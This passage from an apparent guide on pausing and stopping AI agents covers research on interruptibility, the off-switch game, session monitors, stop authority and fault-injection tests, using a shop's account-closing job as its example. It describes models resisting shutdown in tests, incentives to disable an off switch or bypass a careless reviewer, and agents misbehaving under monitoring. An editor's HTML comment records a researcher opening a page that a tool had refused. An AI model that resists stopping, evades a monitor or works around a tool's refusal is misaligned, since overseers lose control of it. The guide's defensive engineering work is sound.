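When an action can't be undone exactly, someone has to choose between imperfect repairs. To find out what people value in a repair, Li and colleagues generated descriptions of harm caused by computer-using agents, along with possible recovery plans. They first asked 20 people with programming skills to explain their preferences, and drew eight criteria from the answers, including speed, thoroughness, avoiding new harm and respect for the user's choices. In the main study, 230 people rated pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the better plan in each pair, producing 1,130 comparisons.

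People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. Good communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more when the scenario involved mental health support or access to accounts. For batch 7, this favours reactivating the 12 accounts immediately and writing to the customers who received refunds, rather than restoring the whole customer database. The manager can correct the selection rule afterwards, as long as the job stays cancelled until she does.

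This is a weak guide to any particular case because people often disagreed. When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance. The incidents were also invented, and customers who had actually lost access to their accounts might have different priorities.

Li and colleagues used the comparisons to train a small model to choose among ten recovery plans written by an agent. On 50 simulated computer tasks, they estimated that people would prefer the resulting repair to the same agent's unaided attempt 67% of the time. A larger model that chose plans using the written criteria reached 61%. These figures measure which repair people liked better, not whether it fully worked, and the agent didn't have to discover the harm itself. At the shop, a model like this could rank the manager's options, but she should still choose between them. The harness should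 check the result against the same kind of postconditions as the original job.

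## How the model responds to a changed instruction or a stop

Suppose the manager tells the agent halfway through the job that accounts holding more than £50 should stay open, but the agent still tries to refund £80 in its next call. The model may be unable to work a new rule into a plan built on the old one. Or it may understand the rule but have a disposition, a tendency left by its training, to finish what it started. The log looks the same either way. The difference matters because a clearer message may help a confused model but would do little to change one that tends to avoid being stopped.

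Most of the experiments below measure ability. The best-known work on disposition is mathematical and deals with idealised agents.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, broke into that reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its full length, on maths problems and programming puzzles. They tried three kinds of interruption:

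- A hard interruption closed the reasoning and demanded an answer.
- A soft interruption told the model to answer faster.
- An update changed the problem, for example by correcting the size of a grid, so that the model could no longer get the right answer by ignoring it.

The researchers mainly used models that anyone can download, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because commercial services don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning midway.

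Accuracy was mostly higher the later a hard interruption came. But when the interruption came early on a difficult problem, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". In programming tasks, the models put some of this reasoning in code comments.

Soft interruptions did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, some models dropped their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer (termed "panic"), and accuracy fell by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-120B did this 53% of the time, compared with 31% for the smaller 20B version.

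Updates caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they came late. The usual failure was "self-doubt", in which the model treated the update as possibly wrong and kept working on the original problem. A classifier model labelled roughly 80% of the errors after updates as self-doubt, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of a sample of 50. GPT-OSS-20B rarely showed self-doubt.

The researchers inserted a sentence after the update, written in the model's voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the easier maths problems and reduced it on the harder ones. At the shop, the harness would have to verify the update's source before inserting such a sentence, because otherwise a customer could put the same words in an email that the agent reads.

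The models in this study had no tools, and even hard interruptions required the model to answer, so the results don't measure whether a model would stop working. They do suggest that if an interruption cuts a turn short, the harness should discard any tool call the model produces in a hurry, since a rushed refund request has the same format as a considered one.

The evidence on commercial models is weaker. Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its reasoning in its answer instead. All three failures appeared, but Wu and colleagues warn that the model performs well below its normal ability in this setup.

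### Changing the task while an agent is working

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents while they used websites. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's administration system. For each task, a model wrote a flawed first request and a later message that fixed it. The later message supplied a missing detail (an addition), corrected a wrong one (a revision) or withdrew an unnecessary one (a retraction). It arrived after the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it took when uninterrupted.

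The table gives the share of tasks that met the final request, calculated from the published counts. The figures in brackets are for runs without the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
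| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models made some use of the messages. Zou and colleagues never gave the agents the final request at the start, so it is harder to tell how much the interruption itself reduced their success. An agent that fails 45% of these tasks may do so simply because the websites are difficult to use. The retractions do show that a message can cause failures, since each model failed between 5 and 10 of the 165 tasks with the message that it had completed without it.

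Most successful recoveries came within about ten actions of the message. With additions, the models took about as many actions on average as in the uninterrupted runs, but they wrote more text, from 38 extra tokens per task for Qwen3 to 1,699 for Haiku. Much of the extra text was wasted. On tasks that Haiku failed with and without the message, it wrote an average of 2,624 more tokens after being interrupted. The shop could therefore have the harness pause the job and tell the manager if the agent hasn't produced an acceptable new plan within, say, fifteen actions of each revision.

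One of the failures shows how an agent can keep acting on an old assumption after the user changes an instruction. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering. At the shop, the agent might similarly reply "Understood, accounts over £50 stay open" and then continue down a list that it drew up before the rule changed. The reply doesn't show that the list has changed, so the harness should delete the old list.

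InterruptBench doesn't test stopping, because none of its messages cancels the job or makes finished work invalid. Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption came, but their table repeats identical figures for different models, so it doesn't show whether late changes are harder for models to handle.

### Newer models still lose track

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, gave the same model each task both in a single message and through a conversation in which the user's request changed, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. They built the conversations from standard tasks, and the request changed six times before it matched the original task. Two changes revealed a detail, two revised one and two switched to a different task.

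On school maths problems, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98% to 82%. Both lost less on 50 software-repair tasks, which are closer to an agent's work. GPT-5.5 went from 86% to 80% and Gemini from 86% to 84%, but GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Several agents had used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching the code instead of changing or testing it, so the zeros are better evidence about the call limit than about whether models keep following old instructions. DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing, but Tack and colleagues had allowed it 200 calls.

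In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for "intent drift", in which instructions the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect the result. They gave eight models 125 tasks, either in one message or through a conversation with changes. In the easy version, the user replaced each requirement's value at most once and withdrew at most one extra requirement. In the hard version, both limits were five.

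| Model | Fully solved, single message | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% |

The other five models showed similar losses. Few managers change their minds as often as the users in the hard version, but the drop in the easy version is already large. Most of the loss came from the changes rather than the length of the conversation. The average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a control conversation with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.47 for the conversation with changes.

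The losses may be smaller when an agent acts through tools. In a preliminary test, scores on tasks that require a correct tool call rose as the number of changes increased. In a live environment with 100 tasks and one model, the changes lowered the partial-success score by 0.10 but left the share of fully completed tasks the same. This drop disappeared when the user restated the whole final request at the end.

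Zhang and colleagues also compared several remedies on a medium version of the tasks:

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.37 |
| A summarised or compacted conversation, in two harnesses | 0.35 and 0.39 |
| The conversation plus a list of current requirements kept by a second model | 0.47 |
| The conversation plus the correct final requirements | 0.55 |
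| Only the final request, in a single message | 0.78 |

Summaries may fail because they can keep both the old value and the new one, or a conclusion the model drew from the old value. Models also did much worse when given the correct requirements and the old conversation than when given only the final request, so the old text itself probably causes some of the drop in performance.

A fresh conversation therefore suits an ordinary revision, such as the £50 rule, as well as a corrected job after an undo. The agent loses its working notes, but these may depend on the old rule.

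### Safe interruptibility

A model that follows new instructions well could still learn to avoid receiving them. The risk is clearest in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error with numerical rewards. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, training may favour behaviour that prevents them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts down the robot and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes from outside.

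Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- *I*(*h*), a number from 0 to 1, specifies whether to interrupt after the history *h* of everything that has happened so far.
- π_INT is the behaviour imposed during the interruption, such as standing still.
- θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect when *I*(*h*) calls for one. It rises towards 1 over time.

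If π is the agent's ordinary policy, its rule for choosing actions, then the probability that the interruptible agent takes action *a* is

θ*I*(*h*) × π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ*I*(*h*)) × π(*a* | *h*).

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every *I* and π_INT, some schedule for θ makes π eventually as good as the best policy for the *uninterrupted* task. After any number of interruptions, the agent comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no learned reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

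Whether an agent qualifies depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the long-term value of each action in each situation. After an action earns reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, each moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the value of the *best* action in *s*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the value of the action the agent *actually takes* in *s*′)

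Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. An interruption changes the agent's next action but not which action is best, so it biases Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two situations. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 per step forever. It can also move to the second and earn 1 per step, but an interruption there can force it back with no reward. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If an interruption takes effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still estimates the value of moving at 2, so it moves. Sarsa learns that staying is better, so it avoids the only situation in which it can be interrupted. Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change. It updates its estimates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one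 the interruption forced.

The proof for these algorithms has conditions that the shop can't meet. The agent must be able to reach every situation from every other one, and must try every action in every situation infinitely often. But once a customer has read an email, no sequence of actions can return the agent to the earlier state. The parameter θ also has to start below 1, because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring. As a result, the stop button sometimes fails by design early in training, which may be tolerable in a simulation but not when the agent issues real refunds.

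Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to a much wider class of environments, but only for an ideal agent that no computer could run. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can be made safe in the same way. The usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models are policy-search methods.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

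Suppose the agent thinks that closing a batch of accounts is worth +10 with probability 0.6, and −20 with probability 0.4 because the selection rule may be wrong. Its options are worth:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a rational person who knows *U*: E[max(*U*, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the agent's best choice because the person allows the action only when it is good. The person's decision gives the agent useful information about its own goal, so the agent has a reason to defer even without a special wish to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the agent is certain of *U*, the action's value, it gains nothing by asking.

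The argument depends on the quality of the person's decisions. If a reviewer approves 95% of actions regardless of their value, deferring is worth 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. Careless approval is more dangerous when the action is more promising, because an agent that maximizes only *U* would then bypass the reviewer. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.8, for example, acting is worth 4 and deferring to the same reviewer is worth only 3.8.

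The reviewer doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the original example, if the reviewer approves every good batch and a share *b* of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 8*b*. That is better than switching off as long as *b* is below 0.75, so the reviewer has to catch more than a quarter of the bad batches. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, which would be below that threshold.

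When the agent's uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′(*U*) is how quickly the person becomes more likely to approve as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring is attractive when the agent is unsure and the person is discerning, but not when the agent is confident and the person often overrules it for no good reason. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

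Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible, because an agent that has no idea what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the person first communicates a preference and the robot estimates *U* from it. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty isn't always enough.

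Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn nothing from an interruption, whereas in the off-switch game the agent should learn that its action was probably bad. Either can be right, depending on the reason for the interruption. If the shop pauses the job because the payment provider is down for maintenance, the agent shouldn't conclude that refunds are unwelcome, but it should reconsider similar refunds if the manager rejects one. The harness can help by recording the reason for each interruption and passing it to the agent.

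### From idealised agents to language models

The off-switch game covers a single decision, and the person's response is the agent's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the agent could learn about *U* another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The shop's agent has many other sources, including the order history and the manager's old emails.

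More fundamentally, both theories assume a particular kind of agent. One assumes a specific learning algorithm, and the other assumes an agent that calculates the expected value of *U* and picks the best option. Developers train language models first to predict text and then to produce responses that score well, without writing a *U* into them. A model that writes "I'm not sure this is right" may not have the kind of uncertainty that makes deferring worthwhile. A trained model may behave much like the deferring robot, but only tests of that model could show it.

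Researchers have reported that, in artificial tests, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Yue's runaway agent isn't clear evidence of this tendency, because her messages may not have reached the model in time.

### Why the harness must enforce the stop

Training can improve how a model responds to a changed instruction. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to track which requirements were still current, and its score on their tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.46. Despite this large gain, a stop control that depended on the model's response would still fail too often.

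Even a far better model couldn't carry out the stop alone, because the message may reach it too late or not at all. Good test results are also weak evidence of how a model will behave in rare situations, such as a conversation full of contradictory instructions, which are just when the manager is likely to press the stop button. An external gate blocks the next refund in all of these cases. RETIRE, the server software from Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, likewise handles revisions whether or not the model has understood the change.

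The model's response still affects how well the stop works in practice. A model that interprets the £50 rule correctly produces a usable new plan, while a confused one keeps submitting refunds that the gate has to refuse. The response matters most where the gate has gaps. If a developer forgot to wrap one email tool, a model that accepts the stop will probably leave that tool alone, but one that keeps trying to finish the job may find it. The harness should therefore close the gate first and then tell the model what has happened and why, so that a misunderstanding leads to wasted text instead of another closed account.

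## Who may stop the agent, and how quickly

A gate that can block the next refund is useful only if someone with permission to close it can do so in time. Suppose that at 5:40 PM on a Friday, a clerk at the shop takes calls from two customers who can't log in. The clerk suspects the agent, but the manager has gone home. If the job is running without batch limits and closes an account every two seconds, the agent will close another 150 accounts during a five-minute search for someone who may pause it.

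### Five decisions before launch

The shop should settle these questions in writing before the job starts, since nobody will have time to debate them during an incident.

| Decision | A workable answer for the shop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pause? | Every employee, and any automatic monitor | A clerk or a program may notice trouble before the manager does |
| Who may cancel? | The manager or her named deputy | Cancelling is permanent and may leave accounts to repair |
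| Who may resume? | The manager, or the deputy in her absence, but never the agent | Resuming lets new effects out |
| Who is on call? | One named person for every hour the job runs, with a backup | A pause can leave customers locked out until someone acts |
| Who answers for effects on outsiders? | The head of customer service | Customers need someone with the power to put things right |

A pause has to block new effects as strictly as a cancellation does. Otherwise the clerk would need the power to cancel, and might hesitate to use it.

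The person on call also needs time to respond. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), Toyota team leaders aren't meant to make parts constantly, because their job is to be available when a worker needs support. A deputy who is serving customers all evening isn't free to respond, even if listed as on call. If the shop can't spare anyone, it should run the job at another time.

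Dealing with outsiders can be a large job in itself. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The shop's head of customer service would need the harness's list of effects, a budget for repairs, and permission to write to customers before the investigation ends.

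### Anyone may pause, but only named people may resume

Offshore oil and gas companies in the United States already have to separate the authority to stop work from the authority to resume it, under rules published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Everyone on a facility has the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is absent or over, and that decision must be recorded in writing. Everyone must know who holds this authority at all times, including when it passes to someone else.

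The case for copying this at the shop is that a needless resumption can send out refunds and emails that nobody can recall, which is worse than the delay from a needless pause. The clerk also knows that customers are calling, while the manager doesn't. Resuming requires knowing more, including whether the approvals are still valid and whether any refunds are unaccounted for.

The offshore rule, however, covers dangers such as death, serious injury and significant environmental harm, so it doesn't establish that anyone should be able to halt office work over a suspicion. A pause button that everyone can use also gives a careless or malicious employee an easy way to disrupt the business. Employees may also leave the button unused. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* argues that pulling Toyota's cord is an individual choice that depends on the team's culture, and that a rigid order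 to pull it might make people reluctant. The clerk is more likely to act if the shop has said beforehand that it won't punish a mistaken pause.

When a worker pulls the cord on a Toyota production line, there is a short time to fix the problem before the line stops. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes every member of staff as permitted to stop the line, but a reader's comment beneath it quotes Toyota's Kentucky plant, which calls the cord more of an alert. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling the cord lights a lamp and summons a supervisor, while the line runs on to a fixed position at the end of one complete job. Lean Blog (2026), drawing on a handbook by Liker and Meier, puts that interval at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. If the supervisor and the worker solve the problem in time, the supervisor pulls the cord again and the line keeps running.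 Most problems end this way, which avoids the work of restarting. Otherwise, the line stops at the fixed position without a further decision from anyone.

The shop could offer something similar for minor worries. An "alert" button would call the on-call person and let the agent keep deactivating accounts, but the job would pause before the first refund in the batch unless that person had cleared the alert. The ordinary pause button should still take effect before the next action, because thirty seconds is too long to let the agent keep issuing refunds that may be wrong.

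Choosing who should decide when work resumes is harder. Hurwitz, writing in the trade magazine *Offshore*, notes that the immediate supervisor, who was responsible for shutting the work down, might be a more logical choice than a senior person. The regulator preferred someone with broader responsibility for safety. At the shop, the manager knows the job best, but she has a deadline to meet and may be too willing to accept a reassuring explanation. After a serious incident, a second person who isn't responsible for the deadline should agree before the job resumes, though this would probably be excessive after a minor one. In either case, whoever paused the job should have a chance to explain why.

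These rules come from industries where a stop is physical and visible, and none of these accounts measures how many accidents the division of authority prevents. Dividing authority this way is a sensible default, but nobody has tested it on software agents the way Anthropic tested approval prompts.

### A monitor that watches the whole session

An automatic monitor can also pause a job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes adding one after trouble with a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Checking single actions had not been enough, because steps that looked acceptable one at a time could add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

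OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. If the session seems likely to cross a limit set by the user or by a safety rule, the monitor can pause it and alert the user. The user then inspects what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the agent had done, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.

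OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is a company's account of its own system, without counts or an outside check, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time. It does show that a developer can pause access, study the failures, test the repair, and then reopen to a small group.

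A monitor that reads the session would suit some of the shop's risks. Suppose twelve refunds, each for the correct balance, all go to the same card. Each refund could pass its own check if the customer records contained that card, but the pattern suggests fraud or a corrupted database. The monitor can detect this pattern on the second or third refund, but it needs the refund log because the agent may never mention the card numbers.

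OpenAI lets the user decide whether to continue after a pause, which is convenient for coding. At the shop, this would let whoever started the job decide whether the alarm mattered. If false alarms are frequent, that person may also start clicking "continue" without reading the alert, as people do with approval prompts. Only the people the shop has authorized to resume the agent should be able to lift a pause triggered by the monitor.

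### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A month later, OpenAI published a time limit for its staff in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The document describes a monitoring system that raises a highest-priority alert when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, paging the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

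OpenAI's rule is useful because it calls for a pause when nobody is sure. Without such a rule, people tend to keep investigating while the work continues, hoping the next log file will explain the problem. But people still have to carry out the pause, and OpenAI doesn't describe an automatic one if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. If both periods ran to their limit, about an hour would pass before the pause. Even specialists may need that long to contain unusual activity. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute detected such activity during an evaluation in July 2026, the institute stopped the related work and contained the activity within roughly one hour.

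The shop can't copy these times. At one account every two seconds, the agent would close 900 accounts in half an hour and finish the whole job in 40 minutes. The shop should instead pause the job as soon as a serious alert arrives, then give the on-call person 30 minutes to start investigating. This is reasonable because pausing the shop's job does little harm. A company that runs large experiments has more to lose from each false alarm, though it may also have more to lose from a real one.

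Watching whole sessions costs money too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (running a model, as opposed to training it), though this varies a good deal by type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so the figure can't be read as a fifth of the company's bill. To limit the expense, OpenAI runs detectors that need little compute on every token and passes only suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more. If the shop's agent used £50 of model time, monitoring at the same rate would add £10, which is small next to £18,000 in refunds.

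### What a stop must reach besides the main process

Killing the agent's main process can leave other parts of the job running. The agent may have started other agents (subagents) to handle parts of the work. It may also have scheduled a program to run later, left messages in a queue, or given another program the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the payment account.

| What can outlast the main process | Example at the shop | What the harness should do |
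|---|---|---|
| Subagents | One subagent is closing accounts A to M and another N to Z | Refuse effects from every agent that carries the job's label, then stop each one |
| Scheduled jobs | A program will retry failed refunds at 2 AM | Suspend the schedule, and delete it if the manager cancels |
| Queued messages | Twenty closing emails are waiting in the outbox | Hold them, and discard them if the manager cancels |
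| Credentials | A subagent still has a working key for refunds | Suspend the job's keys, and revoke them if the manager cancels |

A stop addressed to a job reaches its subagents only if each one inherits the job's label. The harness should create subagents and schedules itself and keep a list of them, because an agent that can start programs freely can leave some off the list. An agent hosted by another company is harder to stop because the shop can only request a cancellation. The surest protection is to withdraw the agent's access.

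Suspending credentials is a second barrier in case some tool bypasses the gate. The job needs its own keys, because suspending one it shares with the shop's checkout would also stop ordinary sales, and staff would be reluctant to do that. The harness also needs a separate, read-only key so it can still look up refunds whose outcome is unknown. Some services accept a temporary key until it expires, even after the owner has revoked it, so the shop should find out beforehand how long its payment provider takes to reject a revoked key.

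Changes queued while a system is stopped can cause failures when it resumes. OpenAI described one such failure on its status page, though it involved ordinary automation rather than an agent. A circuit breaker had paused some scheduling operations, but the systems that assign computing capacity kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once, which took several model servers offline at the same time and disrupted the service for about 30 minutes.

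At the shop, the same fault could release a weekend's worth of refunds at 9 AM on Monday. A pause should therefore block both additions to the queue and releases from it. When work resumes, the harness should recheck each waiting item and release the ones that are still valid, slowly enough for someone to notice a problem.

### The record a resuming operator needs

The person who resumes a job is often not the one who paused it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company resumed evaluations in July 2026 after a security incident, and that the people leading the response didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. A checkpoint doesn't record that kind of knowledge or why somebody stopped the work.

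Suppose the clerk pauses the job during the first refund of batch 21. The handover record might read:

| Entry | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who paused, when and why | The clerk, Friday 17:50; two customers couldn't log in and say they ordered last month | Clerk |
| Confirmed effects | 400 accounts closed, and the 20 in batch 21 inactive | Harness |
| Unknown effects | One refund of £15, with no reply from the payment provider | Harness |
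| Still running or waiting | No subagents; 20 emails held; 2 AM retry suspended | Harness |
| Access | Refund key suspended, read-only key working | Harness |
| Steps already taken | The deputy called the provider at 18:10 and is waiting for an answer | Deputy |
| Promises to outsiders | Both customers will hear from the shop by noon on Monday | Clerk |
| Conditions for resuming | Settle the refund; explain why the rule chose these two customers | Deputy |
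| Person in charge | The deputy until Monday 09:00, then the manager | Deputy |

The record should include the clerk's reason verbatim, because a summary like "login problem" would omit the most important detail here, that the customers had ordered recently.

On Monday, the manager reads the record, confirms that she has taken charge, and checks each condition for resuming. She then writes down her decision and the evidence for it. If she resumes because "the refund went through", the record should include the provider's reference number. The harness rechecks the remaining customers and requests approval for the next batch only after she has completed this record. If she can't explain why the rule chose the two callers, the job should stay paused.

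### False alarms and work stopped midway

People should be readier to pause the agent when a false alarm costs less and when more damage can happen while they check. Suppose a needless pause costs the shop £20 in staff time, a wrongly closed account costs £5 to repair, and it takes ten minutes to find out whether the clerk is right. Without batch limits, the agent closes 300 accounts in that time, which could cost £1,500 to repair. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 20 ÷ 1,500, or about 1.3%.

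If each batch of 20 needs a separate release, at most 20 accounts are at risk and the damage is at most £100. The break-even chance rises to 20%. Small batches therefore limit the damage from a slow or hesitant response. These figures are invented and leave out the harm of an email that nobody can take back, so the shop should still pause on much weaker suspicion once emails are about to go out.

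False alarms also use up goodwill. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. At least in some settings, a monitor can raise very few alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts across tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, or at most about one per 10,000 sessions, and that many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. A low alert rate doesn't show that a monitor works well, because it doesn't measure how many problems the monitor missed.

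The shop should count its pauses and look into the cause of each one. According to Lean Blog, when Toyota's signal board is quiet, the team leader investigates earlier calls to prevent repeats. If clerks keep pausing the job because customers call about closed accounts, the better remedy may be a clearer email, or a screen that tells clerks why an account is inactive.

Some work is more dangerous half done than finished. Suppose an agent is moving the shop's orders to a new warehouse system. If it stops after deleting an order from the old system but before entering it in the new one, nobody will ship that order. The safe points should therefore fall between orders, so that an agent told to pause first finishes moving the current order or puts it back.

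The shop still needs a hard stop for an agent that is doing damage, and the button labels should show how it differs from a safe pause. They could read "Pause safely, about 20 seconds" and "Stop now, may leave one order incomplete." A clerk who is unsure can choose the safe pause and call the deputy.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that leaves an order missing from both warehouse systems would probably not meet that requirement.

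The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These include the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Closing dormant shop accounts probably falls under neither annex. An agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might well fall under Annex III.

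These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to meet them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

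Article 14 doesn't set a maximum time for a stop to take effect or specify who may resume the work, so a shop that fell under it would have to decide both.

<!-- Note for the editor: the account of Article 14 does not use page S6. The researcher opened that page after a tool had refused another copy and said not to look for it under another address. The article's content and the examples of high-risk uses are therefore from general knowledge of the 2024 text and need checking against a permitted source; the dates come from S7. -->

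## Testing that every step can be interrupted

The shop has decided who may stop the agent, but it doesn't yet know whether the stop works. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of agents that work together, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers therefore use fault injection, deliberately causing a fault at a chosen place and recording what happens. The shop can inject interruptions in the same way.

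### The acceptance procedure

Before the agent touches a live account, the shop should set up a test copy with 20 dummy customers, the payment provider's test system, and a mail server that records messages without delivering them. For each case, the tester then works through these steps:

1. Write down the pass condition before running anything, as Khan did when testing frameworks.
2. Set a trigger at an exact point, such as just after the provider accepts a refund.
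3. When the trigger fires, send the pause, revision or cancellation through the same screen that the staff would use.
4. Confirm that the signal arrived at the intended point, and discard the run if it didn't.
5. Wait until every timeout, retry and scheduled job has had time to run. Then read the customer database, the provider's records and the mail server's log.
6. After a pause or revision, resume the work. After a cancellation, restart the harness. Then read the same records again, because some failures appear only at this point.

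Three signals at five steps make 15 cases. Each account also has three commit points, and each signal can arrive just before or just after each of them, which adds 18 more.

| Where the signal arrives | Pause passes if | Revision passes if | Cancellation passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | No request reaches the manager until the plan is complete | Only a plan under the new rule reaches her | No request ever reaches her |
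| Preview | No live record changes, and the resumed report covers every account | The harness deletes the old report and runs a new preview | The harness deletes the copy and releases any locks |
| Approve | Clicking "approve" releases nothing until the job resumes and the facts pass a new check | Clicking "approve" on the old request does nothing | Clicking "approve" does nothing, even after a restart |
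| Act, between two accounts | No new effect lands until the job resumes, and then each remaining effect lands once | Nothing more lands under the old rule, and the new plan leaves out finished accounts | No new effect ever lands |
| Just before a commit point | The effect waits, then lands once after a new check | The effect lands only if the new plan includes it and the manager approves | The effect never lands |
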